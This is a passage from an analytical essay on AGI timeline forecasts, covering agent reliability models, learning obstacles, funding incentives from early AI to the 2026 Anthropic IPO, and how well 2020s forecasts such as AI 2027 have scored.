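Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a metric that models can't game. Patel replied with several metrics, including error on unseen text, the number of open mathematical problems solved, and the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that good methods tend to spread beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. He also described a study he had helped fund, in which Jerry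 Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and machine-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

The argument depends on AI being able to do the best AI research before it can learn on the job, but people get better at research over years of doing it. The ability to learn on the job is also slow to measure. A company can find out fairly quickly whether a method reduces error on unseen text, but it needs six months to see whether a model keeps improving for six months, unless a quick test such as an unfamiliar game predicts the answer. Patel has shown how this obstacle might be overcome soon, which is a good reason not to treat it as permanent but a weaker reason to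 expect a solution by a particular year.

### Learning from few examples

People also learn from far less material than language models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, so the models processed over 100,000 times as much language. Each training example changes a model's weights only slightly, and a model may need many examples of a pattern before it can use that pattern. The need for so much data matters most for work that leaves little written record. Bouchard argued in October 2025 that tasks in which a model has to act have no supply of data comparable to the internet's text, and so did not expect rapid improvement on them.

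Models then improved rapidly anyway, including on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. A trained model can also learn some new patterns from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. The strongest evidence for this is how efficiently the best models now play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though those games are tiny.

Bouchard and Patel disagree about almost everything else here, but both suggest testing a model on a commercial video game it has never seen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. The test would also need to measure practice time, because a model might need thousands of hours to win. If it finished newly released games in about as many hours as people need, the gap would have closed for this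 kind of learning.

### From 16 hours to 14 minutes

The obstacle that people can best put into numbers is reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. This is how radioactive atoms decay, so each agent has a half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon *h*. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

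P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Ord suggests that long tasks consist of a sequence of steps, that failing at any one can ruin the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The longest task that an agent completes with probability *p* is

*t*_p = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

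For 99% reliability, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Its 50% horizon would have to double about six more times before it could do 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability. That would take about two years at four months per doubling, or about three and a half years at seven.

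When Ord tried this curve on METR's results for six agents, it fit about as well as METR's own. It predicted that an 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as a 50% horizon. METR had measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was within the margin of error. People didn't fit the curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

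In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had added a second number, *k*, which lets the failure rate change:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The best estimates were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the agent has a better chance on tasks beyond its horizon, such as 35% instead of 25% on a 32-hour task. But it does much worse when the standard is high:

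| Success rate required | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ greatly at the ends. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain", and neither the 14 minutes nor the 50 seconds is very reliable.

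The data don't establish even that failure rates fall during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a set and 100 hours on the rest. On 20-hour tasks, nearly all its successes come from the easier half, so the measured hourly failure rate falls as tasks get longer, even though the true rate is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) later proved that such mixtures can reproduce many of the curves that people had read as evidence of a falling rate.

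Repeated attempts at the same task help separate hard tasks from bad luck. When Zhao used them to reanalyze METR's data, no analysis showed clear evidence that the failure rate fell during a task. For all five leading models in the older data, it appeared to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao found that this can be false. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of a calculation right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model showed an even larger drop on a longer version of the task.

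The data are therefore roughly compatible with a constant failure rate, but they can't show whether individual tasks have one. To find out, evaluators could record at fixed points in a task whether the agent is still on track. They could also measure high reliability directly, but they would need about 300 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

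It's also unclear how much reliability AGI needs. The people in METR's data fell far short of 99% reliability on day-long tasks. People make their work reliable partly by checking and correcting it before anyone relies on it, and agents may be able to do the same. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result at step 24 and asked for the rest as a separate task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting up work and checking it can evidently prevent errors from building up, as long as there is a way to tell whether the intermediate results are correct.

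### Work that no program can grade

Much valuable work can't be checked automatically, because people disagree about what a good answer is or need years to find out whether an answer is good. Developers therefore can't simply reward models for correct answers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They object that most tests of whether AI could automate its own development use checkable tasks. In one of their own evaluations, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's staff likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which did not surprise Kapoor, according to Newsroom America.

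These are good reasons to believe in a gap, but showing that it is growing requires repeated measurements of both kinds of work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to rerun their evaluations regularly. The freelance projects are evidence against a growing gap, because human judges decide whether the work is acceptable and the success rate rose quickly, though a client's brief makes such work easier to judge than a research paper. A panel could settle the question by reviewing papers by agents and by people every year, without knowing which were which. If the agents' papers kept failing while their scores in programming and mathematics rose, the gap would be real and growing.

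Kapoor and colleagues base only part of their position on this gap. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also call AI transformative, as did Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared it to electricity and the internet. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found ways to speed up testing. Such delays would postpone many consequences of AGI but not AGI itself, so someone could accept this part of their position and still expect AGI soon.

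### Choosing research questions

Some open-ended work is especially slow to judge. A proof is right or wrong, but mathematicians may need a century to find out whether a new concept was valuable. Patel discussed this problem with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson. If nobody can tell for decades which questions were good, developers have little to train AI on. In the November essay, Patel quotes Ord's judgment that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

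Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, applies a similar idea to the field in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering of training models on many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier and good ideas more valuable relative to good execution, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

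Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This reply is strong when the question is already known, and AI research usually has one useful question available, which is whether a method trains a better model. The reply is weaker if reaching AGI requires noticing something missing that no existing metric measures. To test originality, Patel suggests training a model only on texts from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. A more practical test would have experts choose research proposals without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, fund the chosen ones equally, and compare the results years later. The dates predicted by most of today's short timelines would pass before those results were known.

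### Physical skill

Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. Text doesn't record how hard to grip a wet glass. Robots can practice in the real world, but only in real time, and they may break things. Simulations avoid both problems, but they imitate cloth, friction and clutter imperfectly. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, but Moravec forecast capable multipurpose robots by 2010 and was wrong.

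However, robot taxis now operate in several American cities, although driving doesn't require handling objects. Erdil expects full automation much later than Patel expects superhuman experts. Yet he thinks that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Laundry is a reasonable test because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it. Success would be most informative if the robot worked in unfamiliar homes and folded clothes that nobody had laid out for it.

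If AI could not do physical work, it would fall short of high-level machine intelligence but could still reach AGI, which covers only intellectual work.

### Allowing for an obstacle nobody has listed

Researchers already know about these six obstacles and are working on them, so none of them is unforeseen. In 1960 a careful forecaster might have listed slow computers and the general problem of common sense, but not the frame problem. Similarly, models could overcome all six obstacles and still be held back by one that nobody has identified yet.

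Skeptics can abuse this point by saying after each new success that there must be another obstacle further on, a claim that no result could ever disprove. The philosopher Dan Williams takes a more careful view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He sympathizes with skeptics who start from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive skeptical argument, and he thinks the best ones give reason to doubt the speed and scale of change from AI, not its direction.

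A forecaster can allow for an unknown obstacle by giving it a probability. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing unforeseen gets in the way. They see a 40% chance of an unforeseen obstacle, which would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 to 10%. The overall forecast is then

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

Under the same assumption about an obstacle's effect, anyone who gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance can put the chance of an obstacle at no more than 11%, even if they are certain that AGI would otherwise arrive by then.

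The 40% is only an illustration, but evidence can change such a figure. The frame problem would have appeared as soon as people tried to apply the early methods to larger and less tidy worlds. Each time today's systems succeed at a similar step, an unknown obstacle becomes less likely. They have gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours, and from exam questions to paid projects. People have also tried them on far more kinds of work than they did GPS, and so have had more chances to find hidden weaknesses.

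Nobody has good measurements for tasks that take a person months or years, and an obstacle that first appears in tasks that long could be as hard to see now as the frame problem was in the river puzzle. Because of the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues describe, a slowdown might also take a while to notice. The slow growth that Naam found in the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work may be an early sign of one.

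Forecasters also have to consider how long an obstacle would last. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, arguing partly that language models would need a successor and that nobody could take a new approach from conception to AGI in seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, answered that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models was little more than a paper or two, and that seven years later such models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers now have much more computing power and better tools. Bouchard replied that those seven years had not produced AGI, and the blogger titotal doubted that tools built for the present approach would suit a different one. Both replies are reasonable, but they fall far short of justifying 0.1%. A forecaster giving a figure that low would have to be almost certain that present methods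 can't reach AGI and that nobody will find a way past the obstacle in time.

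## Do money and reputation distort forecasts as they did then?

Forecasters who know about the same obstacles still give dates decades apart, and each side often suspects the other's motives. Of the possible causes of the early errors, the incentive to promise a lot has most clearly grown stronger. Simon made his 1957 predictions while working on modest military grants, whereas the head of an AI company may now be selling shares worth billions of dollars. But nobody has shown how strongly money influenced the early forecasts, and its effect on today's is nearly as hard to measure.

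### Who paid for early AI

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force funded almost all the work on Newell, Shaw and Simon's first theorem prover. McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, under a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory.

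AI research grew much larger after 1962, when ARPA (now DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its head, Licklider, argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced military command systems would depend on it. At MIT, a project to let many users share one computer spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Newell later wrote that support like ARPA's "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

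### What researchers promised and how funders reacted

Funders mostly hoped for useful machines, not general intelligence. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported machine translation for about a decade, mainly for practical reasons, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee therefore asked whether machines met a real need. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) reports its findings that the Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65, and that the government already had more human translators than it needed. Sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better than the output of newer systems, because the 1954 program only had to handle a small set of chosen sentences. The committee called such early results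 "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC put the government's spending at $20 million, though Hutchins estimates that American translation research received only $12 million to $13 million of it. He also thinks people can exaggerate the report's effect. Several projects had ended before it appeared, and a few continued into the 1970s.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. ARPA's funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but the agency began to demand more interim reports and more tangible results.

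Sometimes the funder was more ambitious than the researchers. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell, recommended aiming for 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and one of the resulting systems, HARPY, came at least close to the project's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems. Some of ARPA's managers considered the project a failure, and the agency did not pay for a planned second stage.

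In Britain, the funder may have wanted a pessimistic answer. By McCarthy's account, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to help it judge requests for AI funding. The council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025). Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill early on, although the report was supposed to be independent. Agar also argues that Lighthill had always believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he might have reached similar conclusions anyway. The government then cut off AI funding at all but two universities and restored it only in the 1980s. The report's effect in the United States is disputed. The Defense Department set up a panel that raised some of the same questions, and ARPA moved money out of robotics, but the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained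 that the report "didn't affect this country".

### Did money cause the optimism?

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, made the most direct admission that money distorted forecasts. In a 1982 *Fortune* interview that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that when funding was hard to get, he and other researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The remark deserves some weight because it reflected badly on his own field. But Winston didn't say which years or whose claims he meant. He also blamed a shortage of money, which doesn't fit Minsky's 1967 forecast, made when ARPA was funding MIT generously.

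Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960 and Minsky's of 1961 all came before ARPA opened its computing office, so the office's grants can't have caused them. But Simon had other military funding and may have hoped for more.

Some evidence also suggests that the founders believed what they said. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the Dartmouth Conference had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought", and Minsky was willing to offer bets in 1961. Funders may have chosen the most optimistic researchers, which would link money to optimism even if nobody changed a forecast to win a grant. The National Research Council says that the researchers' bold visions grew into excessive claims as they reached the public.

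The 1980s are a partial test of whether money alone produces AGI forecasts. US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the military's Strategic Computing program accounted for about two-fifths of the increase. If money were enough, there should have been many AGI forecasts in those years, but the collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three from 1971 to 1992. Strategic Computing's goals included a self-driving land vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and its contractors had difficulty meeting their milestones. This suggests that people exaggerate the prospects of whatever their funders want to buy. Funders in the 1980s wanted military and commercial systems, while some of today's investors are betting on AGI itself.

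### Who gains from which forecast today

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history. That is roughly 10,000 times what the MIT project spent on AI in a year, after adjusting for tenfold inflation. Leaders of AI companies had already been predicting powerful AI, and such predictions can help a company attract investors and staff. Greene reported in *The Stack* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "confident" that the company knew how to achieve AGI. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI systems to arrive soon, probably during the current presidential administration.

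Many researchers at these companies own shares too. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). But shareholders can make money from systems much less capable than AGI, and warnings that AGI is near may lead to regulation that lowers the value of their shares.

Groups that work on AI safety benefit when people think AGI is near, since donors have less reason to give now if it is 50 years away. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators. The same incentive applies to histories of AI forecasting. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which was investigating the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that people exaggerate how much early hype there was, which suits a funder that takes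 AGI seriously. But he quotes the original forecasts at length, so readers can check his interpretation.

Critics can become attached to their doubts. John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had argued with McCarthy in 1961, went on to chair ALPAC, and his skepticism about machine translation was right for its time. In 1969 he published a letter attacking researchers who believed flexible recognition of continuous speech was possible. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that nobody could make a computer understand human speech. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation at a normal speaking pace, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Gary Marcus has a similar stake today, because he is well known for disputing short timelines and would lose some credibility if AGI arrived soon.

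### Comparing forecasts from people with different stakes

If interests distort forecasts, people with different interests should give different dates. The table compares four groups. The figures for the first three come from Sarma and colleagues, and those for the last come from the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast.

| Forecasters | What they stand to gain | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of frontier AI companies | Investment, higher share prices and new staff | AGI within one to four years of early 2026 |
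| Traders in prediction markets | Winnings for accurate forecasts | Central estimates of AGI in the 2030s |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Varies, since some work for AI companies | Median of 2047 for HLMI |
| AI Futures Project, whose Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity | Donations and influence | 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything |

Company leaders expect AGI earlier than the traders or the surveyed researchers do, as the leaders' critics would predict. The leaders' dates are 17 to 20 years before the survey's median. But the survey is three years old and uses a stricter standard than AGI, and its results depend heavily on wording. These differences could explain the whole gap, or they could be making a large effect of money hard to detect.

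Company leaders also know about unreleased models, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join or found an AI company. Both would produce earlier forecasts without any dishonesty. Comparing groups can therefore show that forecasts vary with interests, but not that the interests caused the difference. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking all the groups the same question in the same month and separating academics from company employees.

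Kokotajlo's case suggests that short timelines don't come only from owning shares. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. He continued to forecast short timelines, but he now helps run a nonprofit that stands to benefit if people see AGI as urgent.

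We can also check whether forecasters ever revise their forecasts against their own interests. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, which made his group's warnings less urgent. In 2026 he moved it earlier. A forecaster who revises in both directions is probably responding at least partly to evidence.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates over the past five years. Owning shares in AI companies is unlikely to explain all of this, since many of the people involved own none. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies have social networks and incentives in common, so they may also make the same mistakes.

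Bets can help because they reward accuracy. In 2024 Marcus tried to get Elon Musk to bet $10 million after Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. But a bet tests sincerity only if the stakes matter to the bettor, and $10 million is little compared with what a company leader can gain from investors' enthusiasm.

### What laboratory staff believe in private

If company leaders were exaggerating progress to raise money, their employees should be less impressed in private. But many are alarmed, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an *Axios* report in which more than two dozen sources described the debates inside the two companies. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some people familiar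 with the debates thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. However, the internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

This is fairly good evidence that many people inside the companies sincerely believe in rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI, because the article is about whether people can control the models. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A claim that a model is too powerful to release can also be good publicity. But a halt to training would probably lower the value of employees' shares, so employees who want a halt are arguing against their financial interest.

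Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives did not appreciate how serious the risks were. Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to understate their models' dangers as well as overstate their abilities. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about the pace of development and repeated the warning when the company went public. The warning could have deterred investors, but it could also have convinced them that the company's technology was powerful.

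### Who controls the evidence

Outsiders can correct an exaggerated forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed questions learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This access is a reason to give less weight to OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models on the answers. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report.

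The problem is worst for evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. The companies own the most useful data, such as internal measures of productivity and records of changes to code, and much of the public evidence comes from their own researchers. Outsiders depend less on the companies for other evidence. Anyone with a suitable computer can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Epoch AI graded models on Epoch's own work.

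One possible remedy is to agree in advance on how to evaluate systems, as DARPA managers and speech recognition researchers did when DARPA returned to large-scale research in the field in 1984. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards then ran annual tests, which attracted companies and universities from around the world. Successful techniques spread quickly, although critics thought the tests discouraged other approaches.

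### How far to discount an interested forecast

A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but not evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. An impartial expert would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing this expert predict AGI should raise the listener's estimate to 50%:

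(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Suppose a company leader would predict AGI 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. That prediction should raise a 20% estimate only to about 23%. If the leader would predict AGI either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the leader is more likely to predict AGI when it isn't coming, and a motive to exaggerate gives no reason to think so.

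The same reasoning applies to critics. If Marcus would express doubts about short timelines whatever the evidence, those doubts carry less weight, but his bias wouldn't make AGI more likely. A forecast that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, had a reputational reason to keep defending his longer timeline but publicly abandoned it in November 2026. However, excitement about AI may also bring his podcast more listeners.

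Lighthill's report shows why people still have to examine an argument even when someone had a motive to make it. The council steered him, but some of his judgments about AI proved right and others wrong.

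## How accurate have the forecasts of the 2020s been so far?

Forecasters in the 2020s have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests and how much money AI companies would earn. But predictions that AI would soon replace a profession, write nearly all code or be smarter than every human have mostly been too early. Nobody can score the later AGI dates yet, and accuracy on short-range questions has so far been a poor guide to those dates.

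### Which forecasts have expired

People can score a forecast if it names a date and a result that outsiders can look up, such as a benchmark score. Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet because their dates are still far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. The institute will declare that AGI has arrived when most of its panel agrees that a commercial system meets a detailed definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

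The record so far is skewed because forecasts of early AGI come due first. A forecast of AGI by 2025 has already failed, while a forecast of 2050 can fail before then only if AGI arrives early. Every failed AGI forecast so far has therefore come from an optimist, such as the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

### Forecasts of test scores

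The earliest results were mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the site's combined forecasts with the outcomes of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of these questions were poor measures of AI progress. One, for example, used a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts also weren't very informative. A forecast that treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero, and these averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site.

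Language models then began to beat expectations by wide margins. Forecasters hired in 2021 expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), first-year results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Its author had also expected slower progress.

Superforecasters did no better at predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Four of the scored questions concerned AI benchmarks, and superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. They gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal score at the International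 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

A more enthusiastic group did better. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had advertised on X and in its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

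| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
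| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 24%, and many respondents could have known this. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure; the companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Even if forecasters had started there and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

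### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions and was bolder than most. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it and published their data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%.

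At a pace of 50%, a change expected to take one year takes two. For example, in the scenario, the leading company reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, or about a third of the predicted pace. SWE-bench scores also rose more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

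The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for coding time horizons also depends on the comparison. Progress matched a central version of the forecast's model but ran at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75% from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that the scenario is as accurate about 2027 as about 2025, though its predictions for 2027 are far more dramatic. Its authors themselves expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Still, a forecast whose events arrived at three-quarters of the predicted pace was closer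 than most forecasts by people who thought it absurd.

### Why almost everyone missed the mathematics

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that he had underestimated progress himself. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had been somewhat closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

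In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year early. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where he expected six hours by the end of 2026 and most others expected three. Todd says he made mistakes partly because he was unsure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. He says he also failed to appreciate that, when scores are low, steady progress can mean repeated doublings, so a rise from 2% to 4% may be followed by one from 10% to 20%.

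Forecasters made their largest error on famous open problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked in a survey when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that median. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On another panel, surveyed in 2025 and described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

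Aidan McLau, an AI commentator, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His prediction was off by nine months, compared with 28 years for the researchers' median.

### Predictions that came too early

Jessica Taylor, who collects public predictions every year, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd's. Most of the expired forecasts she evaluated in *2025 in AI predictions* had overestimated AI. One commentator expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it. Survey respondents all answer the same question, so surveys capture cautious forecasts too. The surveys also mostly covered test scores, while many of the public predictions were about jobs or general intelligence.

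Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known failed prediction about a profession. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for the field.

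Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The number of radiologists doesn't show whether that narrower claim was right, because radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. But Hinton's advice was about whether to train radiologists, and it was wrong.

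Elon Musk has repeatedly postponed his date:

| When Musk said it | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | Be smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

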